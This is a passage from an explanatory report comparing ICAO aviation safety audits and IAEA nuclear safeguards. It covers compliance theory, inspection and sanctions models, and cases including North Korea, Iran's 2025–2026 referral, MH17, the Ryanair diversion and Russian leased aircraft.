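The usual answer is technical assistance. ICAO runs workshops and sells or supplies ready-made packages of guidance, such as one for setting up a national safety reporting system. For the African states with safety concerns, it proposed sharing the cost of the special flights that test radio aids. Small countries can also pool their inspectors in a regional body, though each remains responsible for its own airlines. Pooling does not guarantee success. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025)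 lists six Caribbean states that share a regulator in Category 2 as of April 2025. A state can also get a follow-up visit sooner by asking ICAO for one and paying for it, as South Africa did for its 2026 visit.

### Does the score measure safety or paperwork?

The example of Country A suggests that a government can improve its score by writing better documents, and ICAO's own figures give this some support. Between 2014 and 2024, the world averages for the five elements that establish a system rose by 9.6 percentage points on average. The averages for the three elements that involve using the system rose by only 3.7 points, and the average for resolving safety issues rose by only two points. One innocent explanation is that laws and training have to come first, but ten years is a long time for inspections to lag behind them.

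ICAO has recognised the problem. It introduced new questions on safety management from August 2026 and trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether people use a procedure or it exists only formally. Its expert reviewers had also recommended that the full set of questions reflect a state's real ability to supervise safety.

Some scores are also very old. South Korea's score for airport oversight, 98.25%, dates from an audit in May 2008. On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air airliner landed with its wheels up at Muan airport, overran the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. By then the score was more than sixteen years old and was weak evidence of how well South Korea was supervising its airports. One accident cannot prove that the score was wrong, and the auditors had examined the regulator, not that runway. Serkan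 Simitcioglu, who runs ICAO's monitoring work, said in 2026 that there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results, although ICAO had made no decision. It scheduled South Korea's next audit for 2–15 December 2026.

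## 1993 to 2026: What theory and statistics say about inspection and punishment

Since the early 1990s, scholars have argued about whether countries break international rules more often because they lack the means to comply or because they choose to. Thailand's aviation regulator fell short in 2015 partly because it had too few technical staff, whereas Iraq deliberately hid its nuclear weapons work in the 1980s. Preventing failures like Thailand's would call for spending on training and advice, while deterring another Iraq would require better detection and a credible threat of punishment.

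### Do states mean to break their agreements?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They conceded that nobody can prove this with statistics, because it is hard to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treated a general tendency to comply as a working assumption, arguing that officials have little time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty and so usually follow the rules. They added that governments help write the treaties they sign, and that most feel some obligation to keep their word.

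Chayes and Chayes argued that when states do fall short, the cause is usually unclear rules, lack of capacity or the time that large changes take. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members had to report how much they consumed. Four years later, only about half had reported fully. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help, so threats would not have produced the data.

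Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the roads still work. Governments tolerate less when the stakes are higher, as when American pressure ended plans for plutonium plants in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Their article also mentioned that North Korea had accepted inspectors under pressure. That cooperation was breaking down when the article appeared in the spring of 1993.

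Their account fits aviation well, where many regulators are short of qualified staff. It fits secret weapons programmes badly.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but denied that this makes punishment unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, attends some concerts and hears no more mistakes than at a school that kept them. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier music. Governments likewise avoid agreements that they expect members to break.

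Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. If one cheats, the other can punish it by abandoning the agreement for a time. The threat of two periods of high tariffs can sustain a 5% cut. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even the threat of abandoning the agreement for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

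Their historical evidence is mixed, but some violations are hard to explain as confusion or incapacity. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced under the naval limits of the 1920s. In the 1990s, governments that agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers also made it much harder for an offender to block retaliation.

Oil tankers offer the most useful comparison with aviation. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which reduced the need to discharge oily water. Ports could turn away a tanker without the right certificate or detain it, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

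Downs and colleagues credited the penalty. But the new rule also made violations much easier to detect, because an inspector can check a tank in port but can't easily watch a ship at night in mid-ocean. Detection and punishment improved at the same time, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

Downs and colleagues were right that we can infer little about compliance with demanding treaties from high compliance with easy ones. But that doesn't show that penalties would make demanding treaties work, and Downs and colleagues acknowledged that governments often have reasons not to punish. The two explanations can also both be true. Thailand's problem was partly a lack of capacity, but its government tackled it only after foreign governments had begun to restrict Thai flights.

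### Why states choose hard or soft law

Political scientists call a rule "hard" law when it is legally binding and precise and states have given a third party authority to interpret or apply it. A rule that is weak in any of these respects is "soft". A comprehensive safeguards agreement is hard in all three because it binds the state, it specifies even the number of inspector-days, and the IAEA applies it. An ICAO standard can be just as precise, but a state's right to file a difference weakens the obligation. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is binding but vague, and gives outsiders almost no authority.

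Hard law helps most when a state could gain by cheating and others would struggle to notice, because it makes the state's promise more believable. Hard law also takes longer to negotiate and intrudes more on sovereignty. Governments may prefer soft law when they are unsure how a rule will work out, or when they disagree and want to start modestly. They may also prefer it to avoid the expense of punishing one another, since a trade ban hurts exporters in the country that imposes it.

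Some rules need little enforcement. If all aircraft flying east use one set of altitudes and all those flying west use another, a pilot who ignores this rule gains nothing and may die in a collision. Much of ICAO's work consists of rules like this, which helps explain why countries' right to opt out has done so little damage. Safety supervision is different, because a government saves money by hiring too few inspectors, and passengers from other countries bear part of the risk.

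### When better inspection fails to deter

A simple model shows how detection and punishment combine. It assumes that a government weighs what it would gain from a breach against the penalty it expects:

**A state cheats if its gain > chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × cost of the punishment**

The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment | Cost of punishment | Expected penalty | Result |
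|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate inspection, governments reluctant to punish | 100 | 50% | 20% | 400 | 40 | Cheats |
| Much better inspection | 100 | 90% | 20% | 400 | 72 | Cheats |
| Perfect inspection | 100 | 100% | 20% | 400 | 80 | Cheats |
| Moderate inspection, breach forfeits market access | 100 | 50% | 90% | 250 | 112.5 | Complies |
| The same, but the state has few flights abroad | 100 | 50% | 90% | 20 | 9 | Cheats |
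| Good inspection, but the government thinks its survival is at stake | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 400 | 324 | Cheats |

Perfect inspection does not deter the state in the third row because the state expects to escape punishment four times out of five. Losing market access is a smaller penalty than the threatened sanctions, 250 rather than 400, but it deters the state because it is far more likely to happen. A country can close its airspace to an unsafe airline without a vote in the Security Council, and doing so protects its own citizens. The penalty does not deter a state that has little market access to lose or that wants the forbidden thing badly enough.

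Chayes and Chayes would object to the third row. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, they argued that a high chance of discovery deters a state "regardless of the prospect of sanctions", because it reduces the benefit of cheating. A half-built enrichment plant is worth little if its discovery forces the government to close it. If detection always ends the breach before it pays off, the state keeps its gain only when nobody notices:

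**A state cheats if chance of escaping detection × gain > expected penalty**

With moderate inspection, the state compares 50 with 40 and still cheats. With much better inspection, it compares 10 with 72 and complies, even though other governments are no more willing to punish it. Whether better inspection deters cheating therefore depends largely on whether discovery stops the project. In North Korea, it did not. Timing also matters, because discovering a bomb after it is finished does not reduce its value to the state. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists the ability to detect a violation, the speed of detection and the response as separate factors in whether an arms agreement can last.

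The model leaves out states that break rules because they lack the capacity to comply. A regulator that cannot recruit inspectors is not weighing gains against penalties, and a higher penalty does not give it trained staff. The threat of a penalty can still help indirectly if it persuades the finance ministry to pay inspectors more.

### Inspection can endanger the state that allows it

Even states that want an agreement often refuse the inspection needed to enforce it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the information that proves a state's innocence may also help an enemy attack it. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns where the fences, bunkers and radars are.

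In one mathematical model, one state could arm secretly, and a rival must decide whether to trust it. The rival needs a minimum level of openness to be confident of catching a breach. The inspected state can safely allow openness only up to a maximum, because beyond that the rival would do better to use what it had learned to attack. They can reach an agreement only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

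Suppose inspectors need access to 70 of a country's 100 military sites, but the government can safely open only 50. The two sides can't reach a deal, even though both would save money by not arming. If a new sensor means the inspectors need access to only 40 sites, the two sides can agree on any number from 40 to 50.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The inspected state could open everything to inspection, so its rival would see a breach at once and respond as it would have without a treaty. This seems to contradict the third row of the table above, but in their model the rival's own security is at stake, so it can be relied on to respond when that is in its interest. Governments on the Security Council may have much less reason to act.

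Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003 is their most striking case. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's obstruction of inspections as a sign that he had something to hide, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

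The same problem shaped older agreements. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and British ministers feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for more limited access. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other types.

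Coe and Vaynman quote officials who worried about this danger, which makes their explanation persuasive in these cases. They also point out that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a better inspection system would have prevented.

IAEA safeguards avoid some of the danger by concentrating on civilian plants and agreed strategic points, and by using inspectors from an international agency instead of a rival state. The inspected state must still trust the agency to keep its secrets. Military bases remain difficult to inspect, and Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered civilian plants closely and military bases hardly at all. ICAO audits have much less of this problem because their findings, such as a regulator's unfilled posts,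 may embarrass a state but have little military value.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines a related dilemma for governments, which want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreement between adversaries possible.

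### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevent weapons programmes?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the American research institute CSIS, counted nine in 2021. No country had built a bomb while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

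Sceptics reply that the treaty mainly attracts countries that never wanted a bomb. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries are interested in nuclear weapons, and that 10 of them join the treaty along with all 80 of the others. If the treaty has no effect, and half of the interested countries start weapons programmes whether or not they have joined, then five of the 90 members (about 6%) will have programmes, compared with five of the 10 non-members (50%). Membership would appear to cut the risk by almost nine-tenths.

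Statisticians call this selection, and it affects every study of the question. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. The data are also thin because few countries have built bombs, and a new document that changes the start date of one secret programme can alter the results.

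Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the problem in 2016. Using one country in one year as their unit of comparison, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty that year, then matched members with non-members that looked very similar on this and other measures. If two countries seemed equally likely to join but only one did, a difference in their later behaviour was better evidence that the treaty mattered.

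After matching, countries outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire a bomb.

CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question. Researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference between countries would have to be quite large to reverse the result. A smaller difference could still exaggerate the effect. No experiment can resolve this, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random.

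The result is reasonably strong evidence that the treaty has restrained some countries. However, it covers the effect of membership as a whole, which includes inspections, access to civilian technology and pressure from allies, so governments can't use it to estimate how much safer the world would be with twice as many inspectors or with automatic sanctions.

### Blacklists and aviation audits

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer parallel to aviation. This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses how well countries apply them and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. It cannot fine a country, but banks elsewhere tend to treat business with a listed country as riskier, so they may ask for more paperwork, charge more or turn customers away. As with an airline ban, the economic harm comes from those who control access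 to a market.

The political scientist Julia Morse found in a 2019 study that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing to the FATF's standard sooner than other countries. This suggests a public list can change laws when markets respond to it. Selection is a problem here as well, because the FATF does not list countries at random and those with the weakest laws have the most left to change. A country can also pass a law to get off the list and then prosecute nobody, much as an aviation regulator can raise its audit score by writing manuals.

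No study appears to isolate the effect of ICAO's audits, the American ratings or the European bans on air accidents. Comparing accident rates in countries with high and low scores cannot isolate it, because rich countries tend to have newer aircraft, better airports and better-paid inspectors, and would probably have fewer crashes even without ICAO's audits. Comparing a country's record before and after a downgrade can also mislead. If foreign regulators look harder at a country after several crashes, its record will probably improve afterwards simply because such a bad run is unusual.

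Accidents are also too rare for a simple test of whether audits prevent them. Suppose a small country's airlines make 50,000 flights a year, with one fatal accident per million flights. They would have one about every twenty years, and an audit that halved the risk would make it one every forty. Researchers could pool 50 such countries over ten years, which gives 25 million flights and about 25 expected accidents. In 50 similar countries where audits had halved the risk, the expected number would be 12 or 13, and even that difference would only just be distinguishable from chance.

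Finding the 50 countries without audits would be harder, because ICAO has now audited nearly all its members. Researchers could instead study the years after 1999, when ICAO audited some countries earlier than others, and check whether safety improved sooner in the countries audited first. They would probably have to measure something more common than fatal crashes, such as the faults that inspectors find on arriving foreign aircraft.

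## 2002 to 2026: What happened when states refused to comply

North Korea and Iran came into open conflict with the IAEA in the months after August 2002, and neither stood to lose much from the agency's own penalties. ICAO faced no comparable test until a missile brought down an airliner over Ukraine in 2014, and it later faced two more, from Belarus and Russia.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

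North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. The next year, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze but still could not enter the two suspected waste stores.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments soon stopped. In December North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

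North Korea claimed it had to give only one more day of the treaty's three months' notice, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. The other parties never settled whether this was valid, but the inspectors had already left. On 12 February the Board of Governors found North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council discussed the case in April but took no action; China, which has a veto, preferred talks.

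North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The Council later imposed several harsher rounds, and North Korea carried out five more tests. This case is close to the last row of the deterrence model, in which a government that thinks its survival is at stake accepts a large penalty. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions, which made violations harder to report.

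### Iran is referred, sanctioned and offered a deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building it in secret was not in itself a breach, because Iran still followed an old rule that required a state to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Board had asked states in 1992 to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran accepted this stricter rule, known as modified Code 3.1, only in 2003. But inspectors found that Iran had experimented with nuclear material for many years without declaring it.

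The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when Iran refused, passed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. The IAEA also used its own main penalty, suspending more than twenty aid projects in Iran in 2007. Iran kept building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had a few hundred when the sanctions began and about 19,000 by 2013.

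American banking sanctions and a European oil embargo hurt Iran far more than the UN's sanctions had, and its oil exports fell by about half. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to give up about two-thirds of its centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the other governments lifted most of the sanctions.

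The deal included a procedure, called snapback, to stop a veto from protecting Iran. If a participant complained to the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. In 1946, Bernard Baruch had also wanted to stop great powers from using the veto to protect a violator.

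The United States was the first country to abandon the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% purity, close to the 90% typical of weapons.

### The 2025 finding and the strikes

Inspectors had also found particles of processed uranium at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. From 2019 the IAEA pressed Iran to explain them.

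*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution the IAEA Board adopted on 12 June 2025, found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It separately found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. The undeclared sites had belonged to a structured programme that ended in the early 2000s. The Board expressed concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

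Nineteen states voted in favour. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its underground Fordow plant, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, including reports on the bombed plants and the material in them (World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*).

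The Cairo arrangement lasted less than three weeks. Britain, France and Germany had started the snapback procedure at the end of August. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it and nine voted against, as the United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)* records. UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran said it would stay in the NPT but suspend the Cairo arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled the arrangement in November, after the Board passed another resolution urging it to cooperate.

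Snapback worked as designed, since no veto could stop it. But Russia and China maintain that it had no legal effect and that all the UN measures expired on 18 October 2025. UN sanctions depend on national implementation, so two large trading partners that regard them as void can weaken them considerably.

### Fifteen months from finding to report

In June 2025 the Board postponed deciding when to send the Security Council the report that the IAEA Statute requires, and it did not act at its meetings in September and November 2025 or March and June 2026. The Board's three main decisions are easy to confuse, and some accounts mistakenly date the non-compliance finding to 2026.

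| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance and postponed the report |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Recalled the 2025 finding, regretted that Iran had not remedied it, and again postponed the report |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Ordered the report to the Security Council |

The second resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), made no new finding of non-compliance. It repeated that the agency could not rule out diversion, but for a different reason. In 2025 the Board was mainly concerned with traces of old, undeclared work, whereas a year later inspectors could not account for uranium they had previously measured.

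The IAEA estimated before the strikes that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the material would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this did not mean Iran had one (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026)). Inspectors would normally check such material every month.

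A second war, which began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks, made access even harder. In July, DiCarlo told the Security Council that the IAEA had reported carrying out no safeguards checks on the ground (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*).

The September vote sent the Board's resolutions and Grossi's latest report to the Security Council but imposed no new sanctions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Eight days later Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on Iran sanctions, although eleven members voted for it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). When the Council discussed the referral on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief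 urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, and China criticised American policy (Press TV, *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality*, 2026).

Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites in November. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, and Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

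### Can a state owe inspectors access to a site that others have bombed?

Iran's ambassador made the legal case against the referral in a speech to the Board, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He argued that the law of treaties lets a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He said that attacks were continuing, that nobody could guarantee the inspectors' safety, and that the agency itself had chosen to withdraw them. He added that in 25 years the IAEA had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

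Russia and China supported him. In the *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, the three governments called the 2025 finding politically motivated and said it had "paved the way" for the attacks. They also objected that the new resolution did not mention the attacks. At the General Assembly on 1 October, China traced the dispute to the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and to two rounds of strikes during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

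The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own and that the Board must report non-compliance. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they said that more than a year of patience had brought less cooperation. They also said in November that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Grossi had already dismissed the safety argument, pointing out that his inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout the war, The Jerusalem Post reported.

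Iran's argument is reasonable when applied to a collapsed tunnel during an air campaign. It is much weaker for the written accounts the Board also demanded, since Iran could say where the uranium is without admitting anyone to a bombed site. President Pezeshkian told Fox News in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is also withholding access for leverage in negotiations. The lack of proven diversion does little to help Iran, because the Board can act when the IAEA is unable to verify that no material has been diverted.

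But Iran may have another reason for silence, the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. A report giving the uranium's location would help anyone planning another strike, so even a government with no plan to build a bomb might hesitate to send it.

The claim that the finding caused the attacks is harder to judge. The Israeli strikes came one day later, but an operation on that scale takes far longer to prepare, so the finding can at most have affected its timing or made it easier to justify. The Western governments' case is also open to question, because they described the report as mandatory after the Board had put it off for fifteen months, much of that time in the hope of a deal. In 2006 the report came less than five months after the finding.

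### How ICAO's dispute procedure works

The Chicago Convention lets ICAO's Council act as a court between states, a role the IAEA's Board lacks. Under Article 84, if negotiation fails, the Council hears both sides and votes. Either side can then appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or to an arbitral tribunal. A state cannot block arbitration by refusing to name an arbitrator, because Article 85 lets the Council's president name one for it.

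Under Article 86, a Council ruling that an airline is breaking the Convention normally stays in force during an appeal, while any other ruling is suspended. *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Opinio Juris, 2025) explains that the court can reverse the Council. The court's judgment is final, and the airspace ban in Article 87 and the loss of votes in Article 88 become relevant only after it.

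States have hardly ever got that far. Qatar's case against four Arab states that closed their airspace to its aircraft shows how slowly a dispute can move. Qatar applied to the ICAO Council in October 2017. The four states objected that the Council had no jurisdiction, and when it rejected their objection in June 2018, they appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). The court took two years to confirm that the Council had jurisdiction. The governments settled the dispute politically in January 2021, before the Council had considered the merits.

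### Flight MH17

Article 3 bis forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members added it in 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. A state may still order an aircraft to land if it enters the state's airspace without permission, but must not endanger the people on board when intercepting it. The article does not change a state's rights under the UN Charter, which include self-defence.

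On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where pro-Russian separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the missile system to a Russian military brigade. Russia has always denied responsibility. In 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men, two of them Russians, to life in prison. Russia has refused to extradite them.

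The Netherlands and Australia negotiated with Russia until it broke off the talks in 2020. In March 2022 they took the case to ICAO's Council, according to the American Society of International Law. On 12 May 2025, almost eleven years after the crash, the Council voted that their claims were "well founded in fact and in law", and it adopted its formal decision on 30 June. ICAO said this was the first time its Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members.

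The two governments wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparation with them, with the Council overseeing the talks to keep them to a timetable (Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025)). They did not ask for an airspace ban.

Russia's appeal to the ICJ on 18 September 2025 suspended the decision. Russia argued that the Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict" and that investigators had ignored its evidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). The first argument has some basis in Article 89, which preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) examines whether a state that started the war can rely on it. Russia's position is also hard to reconcile with its denial in 2014 that its forces were fighting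 in Ukraine. If the Convention ceased to apply in every armed conflict, Article 3 bis would not protect airline passengers where they most need it.

Even if Russia lost the case, the Council would have few useful penalties. Article 87 provides for penalties against airlines, and no airline was responsible for firing the missile. The Assembly could suspend Russia's votes. Governments would have to impose any further penalties, and many had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

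### The Ryanair flight and the leased aircraft

ICAO moved faster when Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk in May 2021, because the Convention lets the Council investigate obstacles to air navigation at a member's request and publish a report without anyone bringing a case under Article 84. A team from the ICAO secretariat concluded in January 2022 that the bomb threat used to justify the diversion was false, but it could not say who was behind it. Belarus had not made the air traffic controller who handled the flight available. He had left the country and later gave investigators his account and recordings. In July 2022 the Council condemned the Belarusian government for unlawful interference with the flight.

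The EU had already closed its airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines twelve days after the diversion, and had then restricted trade in important Belarusian exports such as potash. Belarus sentenced Roman Protasevich, the journalist from the flight, to eight years in prison and pardoned him in May 2023. The pardon is poor evidence that sanctions worked, because he had by then publicly renounced the opposition. The absence of another such diversion does not prove much either, since European airlines now avoid Belarusian airspace.

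Russia's dispute over leased aircraft concerned a more technical rule, Article 18, which says that an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries at once, so that one state is always responsible for its airworthiness. In early 2022 Russian airlines were flying several hundred airliners owned by foreign leasing companies, and many of the aircraft were registered in Bermuda or Ireland. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered its companies to end their leases with Russian airlines. Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of the aircraft on its register because it could no longer check that they were safe. Russia, which considered the sanctions illegal, passed a law in March that let its airlines put the aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them, even if the owners had not consented and the foreign registrations were still in force.

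ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Russia that June. The EU put the airlines involved on its Air Safety List, although they were already barred from its airspace. In October Russia failed to win enough votes to keep its seat on ICAO's Council, and it fell short again in 2025. It lost the seat because too few governments voted for it, not as a penalty under the Convention.

A more practical problem was that the aircraft could be detained whenever they left Russia. In June 2022 a Sri Lankan court briefly barred an Aeroflot airliner from leaving because of a dispute with its Irish lessor. From 2023 Russia used state money to buy out many of the aircraft through insurance settlements with their owners. An airliner is worth much less to an airline if it cannot fly abroad without risking detention, so Russia had a commercial reason to settle, which ICAO's decisions had not created.

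### The two records compared

| Case | Who found the evidence | Who judged, and when | Who imposed the main cost | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's withdrawal | IAEA inspectors, until North Korea expelled them | IAEA Board, within about a month | Security Council, after the first bomb test; individual states | None that lasted |
| Iran's nuclear programme | Exiles, then IAEA inspectors | IAEA Board, in 2005 and 2025 | Security Council; the United States and EU; attacks by Israel and the United States | Kept the 2015 limits until 2019; no access to bombed sites since June 2025 |
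| Flight MH17 | Investigators from five countries | ICAO Council, after almost 11 years; under appeal | Individual states, mostly over the wider war | None; Russia denies responsibility |
| Ryanair diversion | ICAO investigators, helped by a former controller | ICAO Council, after 14 months | EU and other European states | Journalist freed after two years |
| Leased aircraft | Russia acted openly | ICAO, after about three months, through a safety concern | Individual states; owners who could seize aircraft | Russia bought out many of the aircraft |

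The IAEA did better than ICAO at detection. Its inspectors noticed the broken seals in North Korea and collected the particles in Iran, whereas ICAO depended on criminal investigators in one case and on a man who had fled Minsk in another. But the IAEA's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because exiles revealed Natanz, and the particles came from work that had ended more than a decade earlier.

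The governments that judged cases at both agencies usually split along political lines. The ICAO procedure has the advantage that a state that thinks the vote was unfair can appeal to a court. Appeals cause delay, however, and the one over MH17 has kept the first decision of its kind from taking effect.

Neither agency's own penalties made a visible difference. Iran and North Korea carried on after losing IAEA aid, and ICAO has never barred an airline from its members' airspace under Article 87 or suspended a state's votes under Article 88. The Security Council could do more, but only when its permanent members agreed, as they did on Iran from 2006 to 2010 and on North Korea after 2006. By 2026 Russia and China were blocking even the experts who would have reported on sanctions, and Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*,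 described the Iran committee as unable to function. The EU banned Belarusian airlines without needing such agreement, which gives some support to the idea that denying market access is a more dependable penalty than one that requires a UN vote.

Governments changed their conduct most clearly when they could get something in return. Iran cut its centrifuges in return for sanctions relief, and Russia paid for aircraft that its airlines could then fly abroad. The 2015 deal with Iran collapsed because, once the United States had restored sanctions while Iran was complying, Iran had little left to gain by keeping to the limits. North Korea's 1994 freeze ended similarly after oil deliveries stopped, although by then the United States suspected the North of cheating.

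### Did the agencies fail?

North Korea has nuclear weapons, enough Iranian uranium for ten bombs is unaccounted for, and nobody has compensated the MH17 families under the Chicago Convention. Critics can reasonably question what the inspections and rulings achieved.

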